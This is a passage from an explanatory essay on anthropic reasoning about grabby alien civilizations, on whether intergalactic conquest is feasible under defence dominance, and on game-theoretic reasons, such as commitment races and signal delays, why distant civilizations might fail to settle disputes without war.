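Surveys don't change the estimate of q. Only humanity's actual expansion would reverse SIA's shift in that estimate. Until then, SIA makes every obstacle that all civilizations face, including extinction, look worse than it otherwise would. SIA therefore has opposite effects on the chance that humanity's descendants meet another civilization. It implies that space contains more civilizations, but also that our descendants are less likely to be there to meet them.

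For any given q and v, the same formula makes every value from 0 to 100% equally likely for the share of space already taken, so the average is one half. This is close to the 40 to 50% that Hanson and colleagues forecast, but it does not require their assumption that our date is typical. A perfect survey that found nothing would lower the average to v³/(1 + v³), which is 42% at 90% of light speed and 11% at half of light speed.

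Olson and Ord treat the low speed as a prediction that engineers can test. If SIA is the right rule, fast spacecraft should be surprisingly hard to build, and projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for 20% of light speed, should run into unexpected trouble. If much higher speeds begin to look practical, something is wrong with SIA or with the model of expansion, and the pessimism about human survival is no longer supported either.

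### Cook's comparison of the rules

Tristan Cook ran all three rules through one model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Eight numbers describe each possible universe:

- how many hard steps there are, and how hard they are on average
- how much time slow but likely steps take up
- the chance of clearing hurdles that a planet faces only once
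- the longest time that any planet stays habitable
- how hostile the early universe was to life
- the share of civilizations that become grabby, and how fast those expand

Cook gives each number a prior, or starting set of probabilities. The three versions of the prior differ in the expected number of hard steps, which is low in the "bullish" version, high in the "bearish" version, and in between in the "balanced" version. Because it has few expected hard steps, the bullish prior implies many civilizations.

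Cook's balanced prior roughly follows Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. They put in the whole range of scientific uncertainty for each factor, where people usually put in a single guess. Even with optimistic ranges from the literature, they found a large probability that there is little or no other life, so seeing no aliens is not a paradox. Cook's prior is slightly more cautious about aliens than theirs, with a median of about one civilization ever arising in a volume the size of the observable universe.

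Cook then updates on the facts that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, that our planet has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will remain so for about another billion, and that we see no grabby civilizations. The table below shows the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe. The ADT rows are weights for decisions, not probabilities.

| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
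|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, class of all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, class of civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The choice between SSA and SIA matters far more than the choice of prior. The chance that we are not alone is 5 to 36% under SSA and practically 100% under SIA. If the presence of another civilization always led to a meeting, switching from SSA to SIA would raise M, the chance of a meeting, by a factor of 20 at most. The share of conflicts that would create suffering, and the share of that suffering that anyone alive today could prevent, are uncertain by much more than that.

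Cook also allows for the possibility that an expanding civilization might simulate its own past or other young civilizations. Using an estimate by Bostrom, Cook calculates that a civilization controlling our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate more humans than have ever lived by using a hundred million billionth of its resources for one second. Most observers with our experiences could then be inside simulations. Including such simulations barely changes the results in the table. The probability that we are alone is still under 1% with SIA, and being alone is still the most likely case with SSA.

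### Why Cook and Hanson disagree

Hanson and colleagues also implicitly rely on SSA, with civilizations that have not yet expanded as the reference class. Cook used the same assumption and reference class but reached the opposite conclusion, a 64 to 92% probability that we are alone.

According to Cook, Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes during their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps partly from how much habitable time Earth has left, which compares humanity with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. Then they find humanity early compared with civilizations on planets of every lifespan. If they used only Earth-like lifespans throughout, they would still estimate several hard steps, but humanity would no longer look especially early. Star formation is winding down, so nearly all civilizations on such planets will have appeared within about 50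 billion years.

Comparing humanity with all civilizations throughout the estimate would cast doubt on the assumption of several hard steps. Suppose that half of all planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. With one hard step, one civilization in 21 arises on a short-lived planet. With two, it is about one in 400, and with six, one in 64 million. Our being on a short-lived planet would then be strong evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren. Either would explain our early date without any aliens.

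Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this repeats the original paper's point that without a deadline, one has to assume few hard steps or short-lived planets. But a deadline is a third explanation, and it removes most of the evidence against long-lived planets. A weaker effect remains, because a universe with a lower maximum planet lifetime has a larger share of planets like ours. Hanson estimates this effect at a factor of ten for every hundredfold reduction in that maximum.

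Hanson also objects to Cook's priors. Their median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, while the median planet lasts 5,000 billion years. Their median number of hard steps is zero, one or three, depending on the version, although other researchers have used several kinds of evidence to argue for more. Hanson argues that an analysis that gives so little prior probability to many hard steps and long-lived planets cannot show that the two are incompatible. Cook also tried a prior with a median lifetime of 500 billion years, and updating on the evidence lowered the median to 7 billion. But Hanson notes that 60% of the final probability was on universes with less than one grabby civilization per observable-universe volume, where there is no deadline.

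Hanson is right that the priors favor his opponent's conclusion, but they don't explain the whole result. Cook's main model includes the deadline but gives it little weight as an explanation for our date. This is because, as in Kipping's model, civilizations would fill the universe soon, but not before we arrived, only within a narrow range of birth rates. If red dwarf planets are barren, our date would be typical across a much wider range of possible universes.

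Both sides accept that the estimate depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. According to Cook, if astronomers established that planets around red dwarfs can do so, SSA would strongly support expanding civilizations in our future. The discovery would make almost no difference under SIA, which already implies such civilizations.

### Why are we not grabby aliens ourselves?

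*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) also uses SSA against Hanson's argument. Hanson reasons that without a deadline, most observers would live around long-lived red dwarfs, and he infers a deadline from the fact that we do not. But the expanding civilizations that set the deadline would fill whole galaxies, and their inhabitants should vastly outnumber people on planets like ours, so by the same reasoning we should expect to be grabby aliens.

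One way to avoid this problem is to exclude the inhabitants of expanding civilizations from the reference class, as Hanson in effect does. Barta replies that if we can exclude them because we know we are not among them, we can also exclude observers around red dwarfs, and then our early appearance needs no explanation.

Another solution is to assume that expanders have few or no inhabitants. Their territory might consist of automated machinery, or of machinery that behaves intelligently without being conscious. Barta finds it odd that a civilization would spread through millions of galaxies and leave them almost unpopulated. If one did, a war would also have fewer potential victims.

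In Cook's table, the paradox has only a small effect under SSA. Adding the expanders' inhabitants to the reference class raises the credence that we are alone by three or four percentage points, because SSA already favors that conclusion without them. The paradox has no effect under SIA, where only the number of observers in our position matters.

### Two sample universes

"Not alone" covers very different situations, and Cook describes two universes in detail. One is densely settled, which makes civilizations like ours both common and typical, so it fits the evidence best under SIA and under SSA with Hanson's reference class. It is still not the most probable overall under SSA, because universes like it have little prior probability. The other is a universe that a total utilitarian using ADT should plan for.

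| | Densely settled universe | Thinly settled universe |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5 | 8 |
| Share of civilizations that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Share of its future light cone that Earth's civilization would hold | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

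Red dwarf planets are uninhabitable in both cases. The 2.5% figure reflects the shift towards low q that Olson and Ord describe. That shift disappears for the total utilitarian because a civilization that never leaves home affects so little that choices made there hardly count.

In the densely settled universe, Earth's civilization would still hold at least 100,000 galaxies but have neighbours on every side. In the thinly settled one, it would fill about half of the space it could have filled alone and be larger than 80% of other civilizations. Conflict in the thinly settled universe would involve fewer civilizations, but each would have far more resources to fight with.

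Neither universe poses much danger in the near future. In the densely settled one, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million. Cook finds that the chance of seeing or meeting one within 1,000 years is negligible under every rule, including SIA. This assumes that no such civilization is already visible. If astronomers have overlooked one, a better telescope could find it at any time, and Cook thinks early contact is more likely to happen this way.

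### How conflict and trade change the weights

ADT weights depend on what is at stake in each universe, so they change if civilizations interact. Cook counts only the cases where Earth's civilization expands, and assumes that our influence is proportional to the resources it ends up with. That assumption requires some form of lock-in, such as humanity handing control to an artificial intelligence whose values stay fixed. The weights are meaningless if the effects of present choices disappear before expansion begins.

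In the conflict model, all civilizations keep to their own territory with probability p. Otherwise they fight over everything, and the losers are left with nothing. For a total utilitarian, the weight of a universe is then proportional to

$$pA + (1-p)\,wB$$

where A is the space that Earth's civilization holds in peace, B is the space it could fill with no rivals, and w is its chance of winning, which equals its share of all occupied space. War wastes resources because the winner cannot reach everything that the losers held. Suppose ten equal civilizations fill a region, and the winner could reach only half of it. Each expects to hold 10% in peace but only 5% if there is a war.

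A higher chance of war therefore lowers the weight of universes with aliens, but not the weight of universes without them. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if there will be no aliens to meet.

Trade has the opposite effect. In the second model, an average utilitarian civilization can pay others to promote welfare, and some of them can do so using fewer resources than it would need. Cook's constant k sets how good the available deals are. With k = 1, civilizations holding 37% of the aliens' territory offer a deal worth taking, and civilizations holding 14% offer one that returns at least double. With k = 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. If deals are good enough, present choices affect what happens in other civilizations' territory as well as our own, and an average utilitarian should act as if there will be many aliens to meet. Cook offers both models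 as toy examples and doesn't use them to estimate how likely war or good deals are.

### If conflict creates suffering

In Cook's conflict model, the worst outcome is ending up with nothing, which counts as zero. A war that creates suffering is worse than zero, which can reverse the result. The argument that follows is an inference from the model, not something Cook calculated.

Suppose Earth's civilization would produce 20 units of value without aliens, 10 alongside peaceful aliens, and 5 on average if there is a war. If present choices can improve this value by 1%, they are worth 0.2 units without aliens, 0.1 with peaceful aliens, and 0.05 with war. War therefore makes present choices matter less in a universe with aliens, as Cook found.

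Now suppose the war also creates suffering as bad as 100 units of value are good, and present choices lower the chance of war by one percentage point. Avoiding the war is worth 10 − (5 − 100) = 105 units, so the reduction in risk is worth 1.05 units, more than five times what is at stake in the empty universe. If the war only wasted resources, the same reduction would be worth 0.05 units.

The reversal depends on the assumption that present choices can change how likely or how cruel a war is. If they can't, the 100 units of suffering are the same whatever we do. They make the future worse but do not affect any decision, so Cook's result stands.

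People who care mainly about preventing suffering have even less reason to plan for an empty universe. They give little weight to the value that Earth's civilization produces, and the wars they could help prevent can happen only if aliens exist. Even if SSA is right and the chance that aliens exist is only 5%, all the benefit of work on such wars would still come from that 5%.

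## Whether one civilization could conquer another across space

In Cook's conflict model, the winner of a war takes everything the losers held. This is realistic only if an attacker can take a galaxy from a civilization that already lives there. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a condition known as defence dominance, conquest is rarely worthwhile, and borders should stay roughly where the two sides first met.

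In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a hypothetical war between two galaxies. He concluded that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that the attacker would use far more resources than it could gain. In his scenario, each side uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is very close for galaxies and helps the attacker. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

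### Lasers, projectiles and invasion ships

A laser attack would arrive without warning because nothing travels faster than light. A civilization could build Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light, and use that energy to fire lasers at a single point in another galaxy. Wiblin puts the combined power at 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which on these figures the lasers would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. To focus infrared light on an Earth-sized spot from Andromeda, the lasers would have to act as a single mirror several million kilometres wide, which would fit within a Dyson sphere.

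Aiming the beam is much harder. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get here. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, but a space habitat can change course. If it departs from its expected path at one kilometre per second, it could be 17 light years from its expected position when the beam arrives. A 10³⁵-watt beam spread over a disc of that radius would deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, roughly a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A cautious civilization would therefore leave its planets and live in billions of habitats on irregular orbits, which wastes some energy but leaves the attacker almost no predictable targets.

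Projectiles can look for their targets as they approach and steer towards them. They also carry enormous energy. An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

At 90% of light speed (γ ≈ 2.29), one kilogram carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, or some 28 megatons of TNT. Two kilograms at that speed match the largest nuclear weapon ever tested, which had a yield of 50 to 60 megatons (Korhonen 2013, *MAD with aliens?*).

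But projectiles are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch gets some warning. Earth would get some warning of an expanding civilization for the same reason. A projectile fired at 90% of light speed from a million light years away arrives about 111,000 years after the light from its launch.

Pushing a projectile off course also takes far less energy than launching it. If a one-kilogram projectile is still a light year from a planet, a sideways speed of 0.3 metres per second would make it miss its aim point by 10,000 kilometres. Light shining on it from one side could provide that push with about 200 million joules, one 600-millionth of the projectile's own energy. The defender would need more energy in practice, since much of the light would miss and a projectile with working engines could steer back. To stop a projectile that can steer, the defender would have to burn out its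 engines or sensors, or put something in its way. At this speed, hitting a milligram of dust releases as much energy as 28 tons of TNT. Wiblin suggests that defenders could spread dust along the likely approaches.

All this depends on detecting the projectile in time. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble could detect the heat of a large fusion-powered probe traveling at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before it hit Earth. A small, cold projectile would be harder to find. A civilization that fills a galaxy could place sensors far outside it, but the 111,000 years are an upper limit, and an attacker would try to hide the launch.

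Lasers and projectiles can only destroy. To take territory, an attacker has to land something, which means slowing down. Lasers at home can push a ship up to speed, but no friendly lasers are waiting at the other end. If the ship brakes with rockets, the mass that must arrive for each kilogram that stops is

$$\frac{m_{\text{arriving}}}{m_{\text{stopped}}} = \left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{c/2w}$$

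where β is the arrival speed as a share of light speed and w is the speed of the rocket's exhaust.

| Arrival speed | Exhaust at light speed (the ideal) | Exhaust at 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.7 kg | 243 kg |
| 90% of light speed | 4.4 kg | 2.5 million kg |

The exhaust also points towards the defenders, who could watch it for thousands of years. A ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas around the galaxy, but the friction would make it glow. Once the invaders have stopped, they have only what they brought, and any reinforcements are millions of years away, while the defenders have their factories, sensors and energy supply nearby. Wiblin thinks invasion could work only late in a war, after bombardment has badly weakened the defenders.

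### How distance changes the balance

Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, told 80,000 Hours in a 2023 interview that war looks unlikely at some distances but not at others. In orbit around Earth, missiles and debris are a terrible danger because everything is close together. Someone on Mars has months to get out of the way of a missile. Sandberg calculates that a Dyson sphere could boil away a planet many light years off, but couldn't hit a spacecraft that keeps changing course.

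The table shows why distance matters so much. It assumes that the target moves at one kilometre per second relative to its expected path and that the projectile travels at 90% of light speed. It leaves out gravity and the expansion of space.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | How far the target has strayed | Longest warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, on average | 25 minutes | 1,500 km | 80 seconds |
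| 10 light years | 20 years | 630 million km | 1.1 years |
| 1 million light years | 2 million years | 7 light years | 111,000 years |
| 100 million light years | 200 million years | 670 light years | 11 million years |

An attacker 10 light years away would have to search an area over 60 billion times smaller than an attacker in Andromeda would. At the largest distances, Sandberg expects the universe to be very peaceful, because regions cut off from each other by the expansion of space cannot fight.

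In the model by Hanson and colleagues, two neighbouring civilizations might have home galaxies a billion light years apart, but they meet where their frontiers touch. Border galaxies on either side may be only a few million light years apart. If both civilizations reach the same galaxy at about the same time, they may settle neighbouring stars, and first contact would then happen at the distances where defence has the smallest advantage.

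### Unequal sides and young settlements

Millidge considers a war between equals, but real neighbours could differ greatly in size, since the territories that Hanson and colleagues predict range from 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Enough resources can overcome a defender's advantage. If defending a galaxy takes 1% of the resources that attacking it does, an attacker who commits more than a hundred times the defender's resources can still win, and a large civilization could use the resources of thousands of galaxies to attack one.

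Conquering an empire this way would be slow. Weapons from distant galaxies have to set out millions of years before those from nearby ones, and the defender's other galaxies can send help or strike back. Even if the border galaxy falls, the attacker has to repeat this for the next one, against an enemy that now knows what to expect. A stronger civilization could plausibly capture some of a weaker one's border galaxies, but capturing its whole territory is much less plausible.

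Millidge's other exception is a civilization that is young or careless and keeps everything it owns around stars and planets. But distance gives even young settlements some protection. An attacker a million light years away sees the first settlers a million years after they arrive. If it fires at once, its projectiles need another 1.1 million years to reach them. That gives the settlers 2.1 million years to spread out, and crossing a whole galaxy at half the speed of light takes only about 200,000 years. The settlers are in real danger only if the enemy is already nearby or sent its weapons before they arrived.

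Earth today is an easy target because it is a single planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin is reassured that nobody has destroyed it in the past billion years, and infers that no such genocidal civilization is anywhere near our galaxy. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people on a destroyed planet could not make it. Sandberg describes the same bias for asteroids: anyone able to look back on their planet's history will find that no recent impact sterilised it, however dangerous the universe is.

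### Torres's case for war

In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, Phil Torres argued that space colonists will face lasting conflict. He expects humanity's descendants to diverge in body, mind and culture as they spread, until they barely understand one another. Without trust, each group will see its neighbours' defences as preparations for an attack and arm itself in response, making conflict more likely even if everybody wants peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

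On Earth, a government, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, can stop the spiral by protecting people from each other. Torres argues that nothing similar could work across space, since even a message to Gliese 581, a fairly close star, takes 20 years to arrive. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim may not know which of billions of civilizations to punish, and because defensive technology has often lagged behind new weapons. A civilization that merely fears a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

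Torres assumes that no other advanced life exists, so the essay is about human descendants. Aliens would have even less reason to trust each other, because they would be complete strangers. But it should be easier to tell who attacked, because if civilizations hold millions of galaxies each, each has perhaps a dozen neighbours rather than billions.

Korhonen also thinks fear alone could motivate a first strike, but argues that fear of retaliation should make such strikes rare. The attacker would have to destroy everything that could hit back, and it couldn't be sure of succeeding. Weapons that take decades or centuries to arrive would also give the victim plenty of time to prepare a response. Neither side would then need forces that can launch within minutes, so the danger of accidental war would be lower than in the Cold War. Korhonen admits that aliens may not share our idea of unacceptable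 damage.

Two replies to Torres question the motive for war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) points out that the most defensible version of the argument shows only that we can't rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Isolated colonies that don't compete for resources have little reason to care about events 200 light years away. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* adds that raiders could take undefended stars instead, and that desperate defenders could destroy whatever the raiders came for.

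These replies work well for scattered colonies in a mostly empty galaxy. They are weaker once expanding civilizations have filled the space between them, because anyone who wants more territory then has to take it from a neighbour. Peace would then depend on potential attackers expecting to lose more than they gain. Even if defence were easier than attack, civilizations would still distrust each other, because the lasers that deflect projectiles can also burn planets. War can also break out when both sides expect it to leave them worse off, if they fail to reach a settlement.

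### Weapons that could threaten a whole galaxy

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that at the limits of technology, offence always wins. Some weapons might spread by themselves and destroy any number of star systems, so it would take only one group to release them. If each of N star systems has a small chance p of doing so in any million years, the chance that it happens within t million years is

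$$P = 1 - e^{-pNt}$$

Among 100 million systems over a billion years, disaster is practically certain if p is one in 10 billion. The chance is about 10% if p is one in a trillion, and about 0.1% if it is one in 100 trillion. Stone is right that small chances add up, but nobody knows p to within many powers of ten, and p is zero for a weapon that the laws of physics don't allow.

Stone has no doubt that **self-replicating machines** are possible and puts the chance that they could destroy a galactic civilization at 75%. An attacker would not need to send supplies, because a single machine could build an army from local material. A one-kilogram machine that doubles its numbers every ten years would match the mass of the whole asteroid belt in about 710 years, so defenders would have to find it within a few centuries, wherever it landed. But they would have replicating machines too, already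 in place and using the best material. A commenter on Stone's post said that a galaxy-controlling superintelligent AI would prevent such an outbreak, and that equally advanced neighbours would have no better technology. The danger seems greatest in regions that nobody watches closely.

**Vacuum decay** would be far worse. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if it isn't, a large enough concentration of energy might tip it into a more stable one. A bubble of the new state would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nothing could stop it, and no warning could arrive in time. Stone gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, while *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls the instability of empty space pure speculation. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a "local problem" because the expansion of the universe would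 keep the bubble from reaching everything, but a bubble that started here could still fill the whole affectable universe.

A more ordinary way to destroy a galaxy would be to scatter its stars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calculates that this would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules for the Milky Way, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Scattering the stars would take tens of millions of years, and the enemy's industry might survive it.

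Faster-than-light travel would overturn most of the case for defence dominance, which rests on attackers having old information and long supply lines. According to Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, it would require new physics, either an enormous amount of exotic matter or changes to the theory of gravity. It could also help defenders by letting them bring in reinforcements from their other galaxies.

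Sandberg worries more about information weapons, such as computer viruses and very persuasive ideas, which none of the defences against projectiles would stop. The more an attacker knows about a target, the less energy it needs to do harm. A message travels at light speed, takes little energy to send, and can reach listening targets even if the sender doesn't know exactly where they are.

Stone and Millidge disagree less than they seem to, because destroying a galaxy and taking it over are different aims. Vacuum decay would kill its users along with everyone else and leave nothing to own. Even if Stone is right that nobody can prevent destruction, a civilization that attempted conquest could still lose more than it gained. Replicating machines and information weapons are more serious exceptions, since both might let an attacker take control of what the victim has built.

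### What stable borders would mean for suffering

A war can be a catastrophe without being an s-risk. If ten billion people suffer for an hour before they die, they endure about a million person-years of suffering in total. Keeping ten billion minds in agony for a million years would cause nearly nine billion times as much. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly points out that preventing human extinction makes a long future more likely but doesn't ensure that the future contains less suffering. For the same reason, the most destructive weapons don't necessarily cause the most suffering, since vacuum decay would end all lives in its path at once, while a conqueror could keep captives alive.

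If defenders have the advantage, such conquests would be rare, and the worst wars would probably be long sieges in which generations live under bombardment. If fighting stays within the outermost layer of galaxies, it is limited to about 10% of a territory of 100,000 galaxies and 1.6% of one with 30 million. Those shares are still more than 10,000 and 400,000 galaxies respectively, so even a border war could be an s-risk if beings there can suffer.

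Wiblin expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. This gives civilizations a reason to hurry, and a rushed launch might leave too little time to decide which values and safeguards to send along. But a civilization that delays briefly loses very little territory. Suppose two civilizations a billion light years apart expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If one starts a thousand years late, the border shifts by 500 light years, and the late civilization loses about three millionths of its territory. Rival groups on Earth would feel much more pressure to hurry, because they would be competing for the same galaxies from the same starting point.

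Stable borders would also protect cruel civilizations. Sandberg imagines a civilization that wants to take resources from a neighbour that uses them in ways that cause suffering. If defence is strong, the first civilization could bombard objects around the neighbour's stars and planets, but it could hardly free anyone. A civilization could also threaten to create suffering on its own territory without sending ships across the border.

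## Why civilizations might fail to reach a settlement

The harder conquest is, the more both sides gain by settling a dispute without war. Yet states on Earth have fought many wars that left both sides worse off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked how this can happen between opponents who reason well and consider the losses war would bring. His argument relies on almost nothing specific to humans, so it can also apply to civilizations with no common history.

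### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two civilizations, A and B, both want a region of space worth 100 units. If they fight, A wins with a probability of 0.6, and the war costs each side 10 units. On average, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A peaceful split wastes nothing, so if A gets anything between 50 and 70, both sides do better than they would by fighting. If the region is worth 1 and p is A's chance of winning, the splits that both sides prefer to war give A a share between

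$$p - c_A \quad \text{and} \quad p + c_B$$

where c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side. This bargaining range exists whenever war costs anything at all, provided that the two sides agree on p, can divide the region finely and don't enjoy gambling. A war between them would then be a bargaining failure, a conflict that leaves both sides worse off than an agreement they could have made.

The puzzle weakens Torres's argument for expecting war in space, which relies on mutual fear and the lack of a government that could keep the peace. Fearon accepts that nothing stops states from attacking each other, but argues that this doesn't explain why two frightened neighbours fail to agree on a split that both prefer to war. Something must keep them from finding such a split or from trusting each other to honour it.

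The range shrinks if striking first brings an advantage. Suppose A wins with a probability of 0.7 if it attacks and 0.5 if B does. A will then attack if it gets less than 60 units, and B will attack if A gets more than 60. With any larger advantage, at least one side will attack whatever the split. Defence dominance widens the range. If A's chance of winning is 0.4 when it attacks and 0.8 when it defends, neither side has a reason to attack if A gets between 30 and 90.

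### Hidden strength

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A strong A wins with probability 0.8 and a weak A with probability 0.4, so a strong A expects 70 units from war and a weak A expects 30. B can make only one offer, and A accepts if the offer is at least as good as war.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A accepts and B keeps 70 | A fights and B expects 10 |
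| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 |

If q is the probability that A is strong, the low offer brings B an average of 70 − 60q, which is more than the 30 it gets from the high offer whenever q is below two thirds. At even odds, the low offer brings an average of 40, so it is B's best choice given what it knows, even though it carries a 50% chance of war.

A can't solve this by announcing its strength. A weak A would gain 40 units by passing for a strong one, so it would make the same announcement, and B would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in a bargaining game much like this one, announcements don't change the demand or the risk of war if a side loses nothing by making them. To convince B, A must do something that a weak A would lose too much by imitating. States build weapons or mobilise troops for this purpose, but these signals can make war more likely.

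A side may also hide a military advantage, even if revealing it could win a better offer, because revealing it would reduce the advantage. In 1904, most European observers expected Russia to beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because it had better intelligence about the enemy's forces. Japan was willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

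Uncertainty about an opponent's strength is a better explanation for why wars start than for why they last. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's abilities and resolve quite well. A war between galaxies could last millions of years, so something other than this uncertainty would probably have to keep it going.

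### Deals that neither side can trust

Two civilizations can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal. A shift in power is an important example of such a reason.

Suppose civilizations A and B dispute a region that yields 100 units in each of two ages. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and whoever wins a war in the first age keeps the region for both. A's chance of winning is 0.2 in the first age but will be 0.9 in the second. If B attacks at once, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units. If B waits, A can let it have all 100 units in the first age. But in the second age A expects 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 units from war and won't accept less, which leaves B with at most 20. B can therefore get at most 120 units by waiting, so it attacks.

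A expects only 30 units from that war. Both sides would prefer a deal to fighting if it gave B 160 units over the two ages and A 40. But A would have to hand over 60 units in the second age, when it could safely insist on keeping 80, and B has no reason to believe that A would hand them over.

Powell gives a general condition under which peace breaks down in this way:

$$\delta M_A(t+1) - M_A(t) > V - \left[M_A(t) + M_B(t)\right]$$

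M_A and M_B are what each civilization could secure by fighting, V is everything left to share, and δ is the weight placed on the next age relative to the present one. The left side measures how quickly A's power grows, and the right side is what a war would waste. In the example, with δ = 1, what A could secure by fighting rises by 50, while war wastes 20. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, the increase would be 10 and the two civilizations could keep the peace.

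Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon argues that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. Civilizations dividing a galaxy with billions of stars could usually make much smaller concessions, unless a few sites matter far more than the rest.

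Powell shows that war over stakes nobody can divide also results from a lack of trust, rather than from the indivisibility itself. If A and B can't split the region, they could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of winning it. A would expect 60 units and B 40, which is 10 more for each than war would bring. But if B loses, it gets nothing, while fighting would still bring it 30 on average, so the lottery works only if the loser has to accept the result.

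Peace may also take more resources than a war that removes the threat, Powell points out, if each side must guard its border forever. This is a serious concern for civilizations that expect to last billions of years, though war is a poor use of resources if the defender is likely to survive it.

### Commitment races

A side can improve its position by making itself unable to back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

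*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this to bargaining by AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It covers how such systems could make credible promises, which ways of bargaining would suit them better than fighting, and how their training affects cooperation. It also covers the commitment race, an idea it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does.

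Suppose A and B would normally split the region 60 to 40. A can bind itself to fight unless it gets 65, and B can bind itself to fight unless it gets 45. Each cell of the table gives A's expected units, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A commits to 65 | 65, 35 | 50, 30 (war) |

Each side gains five units by committing if the other stays flexible and loses five if the other has also committed. A side therefore expects to gain from committing whenever it thinks the chance that the other has committed is below 50%. If both sides think this, both commit and go to war, even though they know each other's strength exactly and would have kept any agreement they made.

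Distance makes this worse, because civilizations two million light years apart cannot learn of each other's commitments until two million years after they are made. In that time both could commit themselves, each believing that it may be first. Under relativity, there is no fact about which of two such commitments came first, so a rule that the earlier one wins could not settle the dispute. A civilization could also commit itself before launching any ships, which could then carry the commitment to places where nobody has the authority to change it.

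Clifton's agenda notes that openness can help or harm. Civilizations that watch each other closely are less likely to commit at the same moment, but they also have more reason to commit, because the other side will see it. The agenda also warns that research on credible commitments could make threats more effective.

### Bargaining with strangers

Some causes of war should weaken between mature civilizations. If neither side has anything important left to invent, sudden shifts in power become unlikely. Preventive war is also hard to time over great distances, because the rival may have finished growing before an attack can reach it. The danger is greater where a mature civilization settles close to a younger one.

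**Signal delays** would make negotiations very slow. Across two million light years, an offer and its answer take four million years. In the talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg notes that bargains are especially difficult when the parties can't act at the same time. If A withdraws from one galaxy in exchange for B's withdrawal from another, A may not find out for millions of years whether B has withdrawn too. Neighbouring settlements at a frontier may be able to talk within years, but they can't quickly consult home galaxies that may be a billion light years away. A treaty between two such settlements might not bind anyone else.

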